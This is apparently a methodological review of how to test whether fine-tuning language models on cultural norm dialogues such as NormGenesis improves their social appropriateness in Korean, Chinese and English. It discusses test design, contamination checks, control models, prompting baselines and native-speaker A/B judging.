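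Tests should separate the norms that two cultures share from those on which they differ. In the NormGenesis examples, American, Chinese and Korean norms all call for calm, respectful condolences, and for emotional support before practical advice when someone is having a hard time. The American norms allow more directness in criticism and requests. Korean and Chinese speakers are expected to respond to praise with humility, so training on Korean dialogues could improve responses to compliments in Chinese but make them worse in English. A test made up mostly of condolences would not detect that problem.

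### Whether the conversation calls for a norm

DailyDialog may contain many openings with no norm at stake, and these pull the win rate toward 50%. Suppose one opening in five involves a norm, and the fine-tuned model wins 80% of those comparisons and half of the rest. It then wins 56% overall, the same rate Qwen-2.5-32B scored in English against its NormDial version. A model that wrote slightly better prose in every conversation could also score 56%.

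*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots adapt health advice to a person's culture. Its 60 fictional users come from six cultures, including Afghan, Māori and Vietnamese, and reveal their attitudes indirectly over 18 earlier conversations with an assistant. Some follow their culture's norms and some avoid them. Many of the opening questions taken from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were too generic to bring out any norm about health, so Varadarajan and colleagues added others on health and lifestyle. They took the test questions from online medical forums, had GPT-5.2 judge which cultural norms each question touched on, and kept only the 52 questions, on 12 topics, that were relevant to more than 90% of the norms.

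The filter keeps questions that touch on nearly every norm. This gives the norms every chance to affect the answers, but such questions are hardly typical of what patients ask. It also relies heavily on GPT-5.2, which wrote the users' earlier conversations, scored the answers and was one of the models tested.

Varadarajan and colleagues also ran the questions without the earlier conversations, so the model knew nothing about the user. GPT-5.2's advice still fit the user's preference for 47.3% of the norms that the user wanted to avoid, compared with 51.7% when it had the earlier conversations. For norms that the user followed, the rates were 3.5% without the conversations and 6.5% with them. Nearly all of its success with avoided norms came from its default way of answering, which already left out non-Western practices. A test of fine-tuning has the same weakness if the untuned model's usual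 reply is already appropriate, such as an American "thank you" after a compliment, because fine-tuning then has little room to improve it.

Two native speakers could mark which openings in an existing collection, such as DailyDialog, involve one of the twelve norm categories before any model continues them. Some openings that involve none of the norms should stay in the test as controls. If the fine-tuned model wins as often on small talk about the weather as on apologies, its advantage probably comes from style.

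### Whether the model has seen the conversation before

A test conversation can be out-of-domain for the fine-tuning data and still have appeared in the model's earlier training. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) defines contamination as the presence of test data in a model's training data, either in pretraining (the initial training on a huge body of text) or in later stages. It adds that developers do not always disclose what data they used. DailyDialog has been public since 2017 and LCCC since 2020, and all four models in the NormGenesis test date from 2024, so they could easily have been trained on both collections.

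One way to check for memorisation is to give a model the first part of a text and see whether it reproduces the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems, and completed 54.6% of them word for word. Two of the NormGenesis models belong to the same series. That is a good reason to run the check on them with DailyDialog, though it doesn't show that they memorised it.

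The check can produce both false positives and false negatives. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) points out that a model can correctly complete a text it has never seen if the ending is predictable. This is a bigger problem in dialogue than in mathematics, because many replies are routine, such as "You're welcome" after "Thank you". Fine-tuning can also hide signs that a model has seen a text. The R1-Distill models showed almost no recall, although they were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math models that the check flags heavily. Anyone checking a norm-trained model should therefore test the untuned version and compare it with models from other families on the same openings.

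Contamination is less of a threat to an A/B test between two versions of one model, since both start with the same exposure. It could still distort a comparison with the untuned version, which might reproduce the original human ending, while the fine-tuned version has learned to write something else. The judge would then be comparing a person's writing with a model's.

DailyDialog's training and test portions also overlap. *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* (2022) found that 23.15% of its test samples were identical to training samples. A model fine-tuned on the training portion and evaluated on the test portion would be tested partly on its training data.

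Translating existing conversations leaves the risk that the model saw them in training. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that models deliberately trained on translated test sets scored higher on the English originals. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that such exposure can escape the usual checks, which cover only English. Filling the empty cells of the grid by translating DailyDialog into Korean would therefore keep the contamination risk, and the content would still be American small talk. Conversations that native speakers write after the model's release avoid both problems.

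### Whether the model speaks as a person or as an assistant

The models in the NormGenesis test wrote both speakers' lines, but most people use a language model as an assistant, and different norms can apply to it. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates the norms people follow with each other from those users expect an AI system to follow with them. In Egypt, leaving a little food on the plate shows appreciation of the host, so an assistant that tells a visitor to finish everything gives bad advice about a norm between people. If the assistant discusses a user's personal wealth uninvited, it may break a norm for its own conduct.

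To test both kinds, Cheng and colleagues generated 40 prompts for each norm in NormAd, an existing collection of norms from many countries. They combined four kinds of request with five kinds of scenario, including a control in which the norm was irrelevant. Each combination had two versions, one that named the country and one that didn't. One LLM judge picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and another checked the model's answer for violations.

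| Model | Norms between people: country unnamed → named | Norms for the AI: country unnamed → named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 22% → 16% | 23% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% → 15% | 11% → 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% → 7% | 5% → 6% |

These violation rates come from a single run, and Cheng and colleagues had not yet checked the judges against human experts, so small differences mean little. Gemini changed the most. When the country was named, it made fewer mistakes about norms between people, but its own manners hardly changed. The two abilities can apparently change separately, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

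A NormGenesis model that writes a convincing apology from an employee to the company president has shown a third ability, but it might still give a user poor advice about apologising or apologise too much for its own mistakes. It is also unclear whether the model's own replies should follow the norms it has learned. When a Chinese user praises an explanation, a model that has learned the compliment norm may reply that it doesn't deserve the praise. Some users might find that polite and others absurd, and we can't tell which reply is right from research on how people answer each other's compliments. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people expect more deference and less reciprocity from an AI system than from another person.

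A test should therefore use the model in the role the claim is about. For a claim about assistants, the model should write only the assistant's turns, and a person or a separate program should write the user's.

### A minimal test of transfer between languages

To show that English norm dialogues improve a model's behaviour in Korean, researchers would need three versions of the same model: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on the 1,200 English adherence dialogues in NormGenesis, and one fine-tuned on the 1,200 Korean ones. The English set must contain no Korean text.

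Native speakers in Korea would write new openings directly in Korean. Before seeing any continuation, other native speakers, with help from people who know American manners, would sort the openings into three equal groups: those involving a norm that Korea and the United States share, those involving a norm that differs between the two countries, and small talk with no norm at stake. They would discard any openings they disagreed on. Judges would then say which continuation better suits the people in the conversation and answer a separate question about the quality of the writing.

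The pattern across the groups is more informative than the overall rate. The table shows how the English-trained model should compare with the untuned one under each of three simple explanations.

| Korean opening | It learned to adapt to the setting | It learned American habits | It only writes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared norm | Wins | Wins | Wins |
| Differing norm | Wins or about even | Loses | Wins |
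| No norm | About even | About even | Wins |

Real results would probably mix these patterns. A model could write better Korean and also bring in American habits, and the two effects might cancel out on the differing norms. The small-talk group helps separate them by giving an estimate of the advantage from style alone. If the English-trained model wins 60% of comparisons on small talk and 75% on shared norms, something beyond style has probably carried over. If it wins only 45% on differing norms, what carried over included some American habits.

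Running each opening twice, once with a line that sets the scene in Korea and once without, would show whether the model needs to be told that the conversation is set there. The result from the Korean-trained version is the divisor in the carry-over ratio.

This design supports a claim about transfer from English to Korean only. Testing the reverse requires a separate set of English openings. A further set, in English but among Koreans in Korea, would separate language from culture. If the Korean-trained model did well in those scenes on the norms that differ between the two cultures, and still followed American manners in American scenes, it would have carried Korean norms into English without applying them to all English speakers.

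## Choosing comparison models: is it the cultural content that helps?

A model fine-tuned on 1,200 Korean norm dialogues may beat its untuned version for several reasons. The dialogues follow Korean norms, but they also depict conversations between people, GPT-4.1 wrote them, and many end with a long exchange of thanks and reassurance. A judge might prefer a model that has picked up any of these features. To find out whether the norms matter, researchers need comparison models that each differ from the tested model in only one aspect of their training.

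### Dividing up the gain

Let S be a score for social appropriateness in Korean conversations. Researchers could compare four versions of one model: an untuned one, one fine-tuned on Korean dialogues written without any norms, one fine-tuned on Korean-language dialogues in which people follow American norms, and one fine-tuned on Korean norm dialogues. The total gain then splits into three parts:

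S(Korean norms) − S(untuned) =
[S(no norms) − S(untuned)] + [S(American norms) − S(no norms)] + [S(Korean norms) − S(American norms)]

In an invented example, the untuned model scores 50, the version without norms 62, the American-norm version 64 and the Korean-norm version 70. Of the 20 points gained, 12 come from training on any dialogues, 2 from training on dialogues about norms, and 6 from the norms being Korean. Someone who tested only the untuned and Korean-norm versions might credit all 20 points to culture.

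The comparison works only if the training sets match in everything else, including the writer, the number of turns and the range of situations. The American-norm dialogues also have to be in Korean, because a set in English would change both the language and the norms. Even then, it is most informative on norms that differ between the two countries.

In the Chinese human test, the odds were 3.6 to 1 for NormDial against the untuned model and 4.3 to 1 for NormGenesis against NormDial. If the choice between two continuations doesn't depend on the third, multiplying these odds gives about 15 to 1 for NormGenesis against the untuned model. On a logarithmic scale, the older dataset, NormDial, already gave nearly half of that advantage, and that half could come from norms or from dialogue training in general.

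Every test should include the model as it was before cultural fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning may not help. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) describes training an already fine-tuned model further on culture-rich data. Across cultural and general benchmarks, the changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 5.0.

### A control without cultural examples

Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, included the kind of control that most of the NormGenesis comparisons lack. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on one set of about 1,000 Arabic examples at a time. Two sets covered cultural knowledge, one paired proverbs with explanations, and one paired poems with explanations. The control was a set of 980 questions about Arabic language and grammar. The table shows the average change from the untuned models, in percentage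 points.

| Training set | Test of cultural common sense | Test of Egyptian idioms |
|---|---|---|
| ArabCulture (cultural knowledge) | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Palm (cultural knowledge) | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Proverbs | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| Poetry | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Language and grammar (control) | +2.4 | −2.4 |

Fine-tuning on the grammar questions helped more on the cultural test than fine-tuning on either cultural set, and all four models improved. Attia and colleagues suspect that general command of Arabic limits the models on this test more than cultural knowledge does. They also note that the grammar questions, which served as the control, aren't free of culture, since Arabic speakers wrote them. The gain is only about four of the test's 180 questions, so it could be chance. Still, a study using only the cultural sets would have had no reason to consider general command of Arabic as an explanation.

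On idioms, by contrast, training on poetry helped and training on grammar, the control, did harm, so exposure to Arabic can't explain the gain from poetry. That gain was the only average effect in the study whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. But the poems came with explanations, as the test idioms did, while the grammar questions came with correct answers, so the models may have learned something about explanations as well as about figurative language. A control for norm dialogues would need to consist of dialogues too, with similar people in similar places.

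### Who wrote the dialogues

Hong and colleagues chose their comparisons sensibly in several respects. They used training sets of nearly equal size, so NormGenesis's better result did not come from having many more dialogues, though its dialogues were longer. They also used only adherence dialogues in the main test, so the repair dialogues, which NormDial lacks, could not decide the result. Someone choosing between two existing datasets needs this comparison, and the reason for the difference may not matter to them.

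The reason does matter for the claim that cultural norms help, and there the comparison is weak, because the norms and the writer changed together:

| Writer | NormDial's norms | NormGenesis's norms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | NormDial | Nobody has made this set |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Nobody has made this set | NormGenesis |

The quality ratings that Li and colleagues collected for NormDial suggest that it mattered who wrote the dialogues, at least in Chinese. On a five-point scale, annotators gave ChatGPT's Chinese dialogues 3.78 for both naturalness and sounding like a native speaker, while dialogues that native speakers wrote for the study scored 4.50 and 4.60. In English, ChatGPT's dialogues scored higher than the human ones for naturalness (4.41 against 4.15) and slightly lower for nativeness (4.78 against 4.95). NormDial was thus a good example of English conversation but a weak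 one of Chinese, and NormGenesis beat it by far more in Chinese than in English.

Filling one of the empty cells would help separate the two influences. GPT-4.1 could write new dialogues from NormDial's norms and situations, with the same number of turns as NormGenesis dialogues. If a model trained on these dialogues matched the NormGenesis model, better and longer writing would explain most of the original advantage. If it still did clearly worse, the norms or the situations would be the more likely cause.

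SODA comes closest to a set without cultural norms, but it has the same weakness, since an older model than GPT-4.1 wrote it. A better control would use GPT-4.1 to write dialogues for the same speakers and places without giving it a norm. GPT-4.1 would still have employees apologise to their managers, because it learned many norms in training, so a comparison with this control would show what the list of 120 subnorms adds.

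In the ProsocialDialog test, the NormDial model may also have learned to continue violations without repairing them. The NormGenesis set contained repairs as well as unrepaired violations, which made up about 1,410 of its 4,231 dialogues if Hong and colleagues drew equally on their three dialogue types. Testing the untuned GPT-4o-mini on the same 100 openings could have shown whether training on NormDial did harm. If it broke fewer norms than the NormDial model, the 82% preference for the NormGenesis model would partly reflect that harm.

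### Style and norms

Some research suggests that a small fine-tuning set mainly changes a model's style. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis (2023), a language model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. The best-known evidence is that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises later supporting evidence that fine-tuning mostly changed how likely the model was to use certain stylistic words and largely preserved how it represents meaning.

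Critics object that performance on many tasks continues to improve with much more training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace the dispute to vague terms such as "knowledge", and propose something measurable instead. They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a score of at least δ:

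C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The program can contain compressed training examples, a small adjustment to the weights or a prompt. Nobody can compute the minimum program size exactly, but the size of any program that works is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for models to perform strongly on some of these tasks.

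Solving mathematics problems takes more than style, so a small training set can evidently bring out substantial abilities that a model already has. Similarly, 1,200 dialogues could bring out manners that a model already has, but they are less likely to teach it a norm missing from its pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites work in which forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning made it less consistent and more prone to invent things.

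Style and content also overlap in manners. A Korean speaker marks respect through verb endings and forms of address, so choosing the right ending is both a point of style and what the norm requires. A model that has learned the norm, and not just a style, should change its wording with the situation. To check this, testers could take an opening in which an employee apologises to the company president and replace the president with a close friend. A model that has learned the norm should apologise formally to the president and casually to the friend, while one that has picked up only the tone of the NormGenesis dialogues would promise both of them to be more careful in future.

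Research on survey answers shows that fine-tuning can shift a model's average behaviour without teaching it such distinctions. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), da Silva, Lukk and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of six models, one on typical German answers to the World Values Survey and one on typical Mexican answers. They compared each version with its untuned model on four questions outside the training data, including how happy people are and whether they trust others. Mexican fine-tuning moved the average answer slightly closer to the Mexican average, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not make the models better at reproducing which groups of Mexicans, by age, education and so on, answer alike. German fine-tuning did not improve this for Germans either, and in sampled answers it moved the averages away from the German one.

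These results come from questionnaires, and the six models worked only in English. But a norm-trained model could fail in a similar way by becoming more deferential to everyone. It would do better than its untuned version on a test made up mostly of conversations with bosses and teachers, but that would be weak evidence that it can tell a boss from a friend.

### Putting the norm in the prompt

A simpler alternative to fine-tuning is to write the norm into the untuned model's prompt. If this works equally well, the training was unnecessary. It would also mean that the model could already follow the norm and only needed the prompt to state it.

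Researchers have to decide how much cultural information to include in the prompt. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) compared three kinds of prompt for translating English emails into Japanese. One asked only for a translation, another described the recipient's cultural background, and a third gave explicit guidance on Japanese communication norms. Each Japanese participant rated, in random order, all three translations of the same five emails, which included an apology and a refusal. The NormGenesis test used only the plainest kind of prompt.

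A prompt that states the one relevant norm gives the untuned model help that the fine-tuned model doesn't get. A fairer prompt would contain all 120 subnorms for the language and let the model find the one that applies. Judging by the published examples, the list would be a few thousand words long, which fits easily into a prompt.

A model may also infer a norm from the conversation itself. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) tested this with 38 invented group chats. The members of each group follow an unstated rule, such as deflecting praise or answering bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. The model reads the chat and writes the next message, and an LLM judge checks whether the message follows the rule. To make sure ordinary politeness wouldn't be enough to pass, Winiarek and colleagues first gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview each candidate chat without the examples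 of the rule, and dropped the chat if the model followed the rule anyway.

Eight models answered each chat three times under each of four prompts, and passed if at least two answers followed the rule.

| Instruction to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Write the next message | 33.2% |
| Reply only to the last message | 32.6% |
| Fit in with the group's tone and habits | 32.2% |
| There may be a repeated local pattern or norm | 46.1% |

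Two models account for most of the gain in the last row. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by 47.4 points to 84.2%, and Claude Fable 5 rose by 34.2 points to 81.6%. Neither failed a chat it had passed with the plain prompt. The other six models gained about 3.5 points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemma 3-27B each gained 10.5, GPT-5.5 changed little, and Mistral Medium 3.1 lost 10.5. Opus passed seven chats it had failed with the plain prompt, but failed three it had passed.

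Gemini's gain may be somewhat inflated. The filter removed chats that were easy for a closely related model, which left Gemini 3.1 Pro more room to improve, and the judge was also a Gemini model. Claude Fable 5 comes from another company and did almost as well, so the effect is probably real for the strongest models. It is doubtful that the effect extends to the NormGenesis models, because Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of two of them, gained nothing from the hint. However, the hint never stated the rule, and a well-known national norm that the prompt states outright may be easier to follow.

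In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues combined training with prompting. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to read a situation and write down the norms that apply. A second model, Qwen3.5-4B, whose weights were unchanged, then answered the user with those norms in its prompt. The training data consisted of 1,290 scenarios covering 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. In each scenario, someone follows the norm, someone breaks it, or nobody has acted yet.

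Zhang and colleagues compared this system with a well-chosen range of alternatives. The prompts in SafeWorld and CultureBank are requests for advice in situations where a cultural norm matters. Coverage is the share of answers with at least one claim that matches the reference norm. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference norm, averaged over all answers. SOCIAL has 2,315 multiple-choice questions on social studies. All figures are percentages.

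| How Qwen3.5-4B answered | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness | SOCIAL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 | 94.0 |
| With three sample answers in the prompt | 58.6 | 35.5 | 77.8 | 24.1 | 96.2 |
| After fine-tuning on sample answers | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 83.5 |
| With norms from the untrained 9B model | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 | 94.6 |
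| With norms from the untrained 9B model, given three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 | 94.8 |
| With norms from the trained 9B model (NormCraft) | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 | 97.7 |

NormCraft has the highest score in every column except CultureBank faithfulness, where the fine-tuned 4B model leads. That model is the nearest equivalent to the NormGenesis method, since it was trained on sample answers to the same scenarios. It scored higher than direct answers on three of the four advice measures, but more than ten points lower on SOCIAL.

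The rows with the untrained 9B model show how much of NormCraft's advantage comes from training. On SafeWorld, NormCraft's coverage is 24.4 points higher than that of direct answers. Having the untrained model write down the norms accounts for 20.3 of those points, and training adds the other 4.1. Training accounts for a larger share of the gains in SafeWorld faithfulness (9.8 of 21.5 points) and on SOCIAL (3.1 of 3.7). On CultureBank, norms from the untrained model reduced coverage by 13.6 points, and training brought it back to the level of direct answers. Part of that drop may come from the CultureBank scoring, which gave zero whenever the 9B model failed to produce usable norms.

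Large general models did well in the same role without special training. Coverage on SafeWorld reached 84.3% with norms from Claude Opus 5.5 and 82.4% with norms from Claude Haiku 4.5, both above NormCraft. NormCraft's faithfulness was about equal to Haiku's and higher than Opus's, and NormCraft remained ahead on SOCIAL. Its trained norm writer also raised SafeWorld coverage for all fourteen models that Zhang and colleagues tried, by 13.5 to 36.4 points, with the largest gains for the smallest models. On SOCIAL, it helped ten of eleven models, and the exception already scored 99.3% without it.

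An LLM judge produced the SafeWorld and CultureBank scores. Two people also checked answers to 50 SafeWorld situations without knowing which system had written them. They found answers clearly better with norms in the prompt than without, but training no longer had an advantage. Coverage was 75% with the untrained 9B model and three examples, and 73% with NormCraft, a difference well within the margin of error. A researcher who compared NormCraft only with direct answers would have credited training with a 22-point gain in this sample, although prompting the untrained model with three examples achieved just as much.

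### What each comparison rules out

The table assumes that the norm-trained model wins by more than chance, on openings that involve a norm.

| Comparison model | Explanation that a win rules out | What could still explain the win | Used in NormGenesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | Fine-tuning changed nothing or did harm | Any feature of the training dialogues | Only in the human tests, in Korean and Chinese |
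| Untuned model with the norm in its prompt | A reminder would have worked as well | Better writing, or practice at dialogue | No |
| Model trained on equally many dialogues without norms, by the same writer | Any well-written dialogues would have helped | Training on norms in general, whatever the culture | In part: SODA, in English only and by another writer |
| Model trained on another culture's norms, in the same language and by the same writer | General politeness, or attention to norms of any kind | Little apart from this culture's norms | No |
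| Model trained on a rival norm dataset | Any existing norm dataset would have done as well | The writer, the length of the dialogues or the choice of situations | Yes, in English and Chinese |

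## Running the A/B test with native speakers

Blind choices by native speakers are the most direct evidence that a fine-tuned model behaves more appropriately than a comparison model. However, details of the procedure can change the preference rate as much as the fine-tuning does. Much of what researchers know about these details comes from tests of chatbots between 2019 and 2023. Those chatbots are obsolete, but the lessons about judging probably still hold because the judges were people.

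### Preparing the pairs

Researchers should fix the list of openings before any model continues them, so that nobody can later drop the ones on which a favoured model does badly. Both models should get the same instruction, number of turns and temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Researchers should also use each model's first continuation, because picking the best of several would overstate that model's quality. Hong and colleagues report a temperature of 0.7 for generating data and zero for evaluation, but it is unclear which they used for the continuations.

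Five turns from one model can be much longer than five from another. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared two versions of a chatbot called BlenderBot that were identical except that one had to write at least 20 tokens per reply. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) read whole conversations side by side and chose the wordier version in 77% of comparisons. The NormGenesis model's win rate over its untuned version in Korean was lower, at 68%. The crowdworkers were picking a partner for a long conversation, where detail may be an advantage, but it may not be one in an apology. Researchers should still report the length of both models' continuations and check whether the preference holds among pairs of similar length.

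Two models will sometimes write the same thing, especially after a routine opening. For *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026), five native Chinese speakers chose between translations of counselling dialogues, and the researchers included only utterances whose translations differed. Leaving out identical pairs saves the judges' time but exaggerates the difference between the systems. Suppose 30 of 100 pairs are identical and the fine-tuned model wins 49 of the other 70. Its preference rate is 70% if the identical pairs are left out and 64% if each of them counts as half a win.

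Hiding the models' names prevents judges from favouring an author, a bias that *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines in judgements of literary style. But judges could soon learn to recognise a model from its text, for example if it writes stage directions like those in some NormGenesis dialogues. Researchers can delete stage directions from both continuations and limit the number of pairs each person sees. They should also randomise the order for every pair and every judge, in case some people favour the first text.

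*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), which describes an influential method for comparing chatbots, tested the method by comparing a model with itself. The results were close to 50–50, as they should be. It also limited each crowdworker to a few comparisons, because the results were more repeatable when no single person had much influence. Hong and colleagues had only two Chinese judges, so each had a large influence.

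### The wording of the question

Li, Weston and Roller tried 13 question wordings before their main tests. For each, about 20 people compared the same two conversations, one between two people and one between a person and a weak chatbot. When asked which speaker they would call interesting if they had to call one interesting and the other boring, 86.7% gave the same answer. When asked "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?", only 69.6% did. With about 20 people, this gap amounts to three or four answers and could be chance, but a trial this small is easy to run. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused the best wordings exactly. High agreement does not prove that judges understood a question as intended, though, because they could all answer a question about appropriateness by choosing the more fluent text.

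Hong and colleagues list the criteria in one place as social appropriateness, fluency and overall quality, but their published prompt is different, so it is uncertain exactly what the native speakers were asked. Both versions mix social appropriateness with the quality of the writing.

In an invented example, a company president points out that a Korean employee has presented wrong figures. One of the Korean norms in NormGenesis is to apologise to a superior at once, without excuses. In continuation A, the employee explains in smooth, idiomatic Korean that the accounting team changed the data, and never apologises. In continuation B, he apologises immediately, but in stiff and repetitive Korean.

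| Criterion | A: fluent excuse | B: clumsy apology |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 5 | 3 |
| Coherence | 5 | 3 |
| Norm fit | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.7 |

A judge who gives naturalness, coherence and norm fit equal weight picks A, even though A breaks the norm. If naturalness and coherence have equal weight, B wins only when norm fit has more than 40% of the total weight.

Dialogues that are rude but sound natural are common in the NormGenesis data. Korean raters scored the violation dialogues almost as high as the adherence dialogues for naturalness (4.125 against 4.25 out of 5), but much lower for norm fit (1.375 against 4.5). LLM judges also have trouble with questions that combine several criteria. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), they had five criteria to consider, and their overall verdicts matched their style scores almost perfectly.

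The remedy is to ask judges about manners and writing quality separately. *TurnGuide* (2025), a study of spoken dialogue, gave judges a single criterion, the meaning and coherence of what the speakers say, and told them not to decide mainly on voice quality or accent. A norm test could ask, "Which continuation better fits how people in Korea expect an employee to speak to a company president?" and tell judges to ignore clumsy grammar unless it changes the level of respect. A second question would ask which continuation is better written.

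Researchers who also want an overall preference have to decide when to ask for it. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer speech in Indian languages, listeners gave their overall preference first and could not change it after seeing six narrower questions. This order keeps the narrower questions from influencing the overall choice, but that choice can still influence the later answers.

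Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found evidence of that kind of influence. They had crowdworkers mark errors in model outputs, some of them paired with the wrong request. The crowdworkers correctly marked the mismatched outputs as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, although a mismatched request does not make a fact false. The crowdworkers also overlooked more factual errors when the tone was assertive. The NormGenesis ratings may reflect a similar effect. For consistency, which Hong and colleagues define as logical flow, Korean raters gave the violation dialogues 2.5 and the adherence dialogues 4.5. Some violation dialogues may be less logical, but perhaps the raters also marked them down for rudeness.

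Hosking and colleagues had separate groups of people judge overall quality and specific errors. A norm test could likewise have one group judge manners and another judge writing, though this would require recruiting twice as many people.

Asking judges for a short reason helps show what they responded to. When Smith and colleagues compared the two versions of BlenderBot that differed in length, words like "information" and "detailed" often appeared in the reasons. In *HEART* (2026), which compared human and model replies in emotional-support conversations, judges gave reasons without seeing the researchers' scoring guide, so they could not simply repeat its terms. If Korean judges mostly write that the winning text "sounds natural", the result is weak evidence about norms. It would be stronger evidence if they commented on how the employee addresses the president.

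### Ties, ratings and single turns

A forced choice makes judges report even slight preferences, but when they see no difference, their guesses pull the preference rate towards 50%. Allowing ties avoids this, as long as the researchers say how they count them. *From Script to Drama* (2026), on computer-generated spoken dialogue, reports the raw counts. In one comparison, three raters judged each of 30 pairs, giving the new system 52 wins, 15 ties and 23 losses. Its preference rate is 58% if ties count as failures, 66% if they count as half a win, and 69% if they are excluded.

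It also helps to split the tie option into "both good" and "both bad", as in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*. A fine-tuned model could win 68% of forced choices whether both models are polite or both are rude.

Ratings from 1 to 5 answer that question more directly, but people use the scale differently. Smith and colleagues found that ratings depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available. Direct comparison is often more sensitive. On a set of conversations about factual topics, Li, Weston and Roller found statistically significant differences in eight of ten match-ups with ACUTE-EVAL and in six with earlier ratings. But ratings were not less sensitive when Smith and colleagues compared a large and a small BlenderBot. The large one won 60% of the time by ratings of whole conversations and 56% by direct comparison.

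A more sensitive method also picks up differences that should not matter. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports an extreme case in which adding a second of silence to both ends of a clip hardly changed an automated speech judge's rating, but in direct comparisons the judge chose the clip with the silence only 7% of the time. People might react the same way to a difference in layout. A good compromise is to have judges choose between the continuations and then rate the norm fit of each.

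Judges can also choose after every turn instead of comparing whole conversations. Smith and colleagues used both methods to compare BlenderBot with a version of the same size that wasn't fine-tuned on dialogue. When crowdworkers compared whole conversations, they preferred the fine-tuned version 70% of the time. When they chatted with the models and chose between two replies at each turn, it won most of the turns in 93% of conversations. Part of this gap comes from counting conversations rather than turns, since it won only 82% of the individual turns, excluding the first in each conversation. Smith and colleagues suggest that senseless replies are more obvious to someone taking part in the conversation.

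Choosing turn by turn would work well for a mistake within one line, such as the wrong form of address, but less well for repairing a violation, which may take several turns. The two conversations also diverge after the first reply, so the researchers have to decide which one to continue. Smith and colleagues continued from the reply the crowdworker had chosen, whereas *Multilingual KokoroChat* used earlier turns from a randomly selected system.

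Raters who judge whole conversations may give too much weight to the last turns. In Smith and colleagues' data, ratings of later turns were more closely related to the final rating, possibly because people remembered those turns best. A model that has learned the long, warm endings of the NormGenesis dialogues might therefore be rated too highly overall because of its last two turns.

The results can also depend on who writes the other side of the conversation. In ACUTE-EVAL, judges compare only one speaker from each conversation. Most chatbots ranked the same whether they talked to people or to themselves, but one beat a simple baseline in 55% of comparisons when both had talked to people and in only 26% when each had talked to itself. The NormGenesis models wrote both sides, so their ranking might change if people wrote one side.

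Instead of stating a preference, judges could answer yes-or-no questions about each turn. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, used 16 such questions, including whether a reply was insulting and whether it reacted appropriately to someone's emotions. They concluded that this method is better suited to measuring separate qualities than ratings or comparisons are. Asking about norms this way would show how often each model breaks one, which a preference rate cannot show.

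### Who can judge appropriateness

Hong and colleagues chose their six graduate students from outside the research team, each with more than ten years in the culture. They report agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Alpha was 0.81 for the Korean group and 0.72 for the Chinese group. These figures seem to come from the scale ratings, not the A/B choices, and raters who agree that a rude dialogue is worse than a polite one can still disagree about which of two polite continuations is better.

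Graduate students are also a narrow group. Since replies to compliments in Xi'an changed so much between Chen's 1993 study and the later one, a panel of students might prefer a reply that their grandparents would find conceited. To support a claim about Korean manners in general, the panel should include people of different ages and regions, and managers as well as employees.

A test of the American norms in NormGenesis needs people who know the United States as well as speak fluent English. *SpokenUS* (2026), a study of simulated users of spoken dialogue systems, accepted native English speakers and people who had lived in Australia, Canada, the United States or the United Kingdom for at least three years. That is reasonable for judging whether speech sounds human, but some people who meet those criteria may not know American norms.

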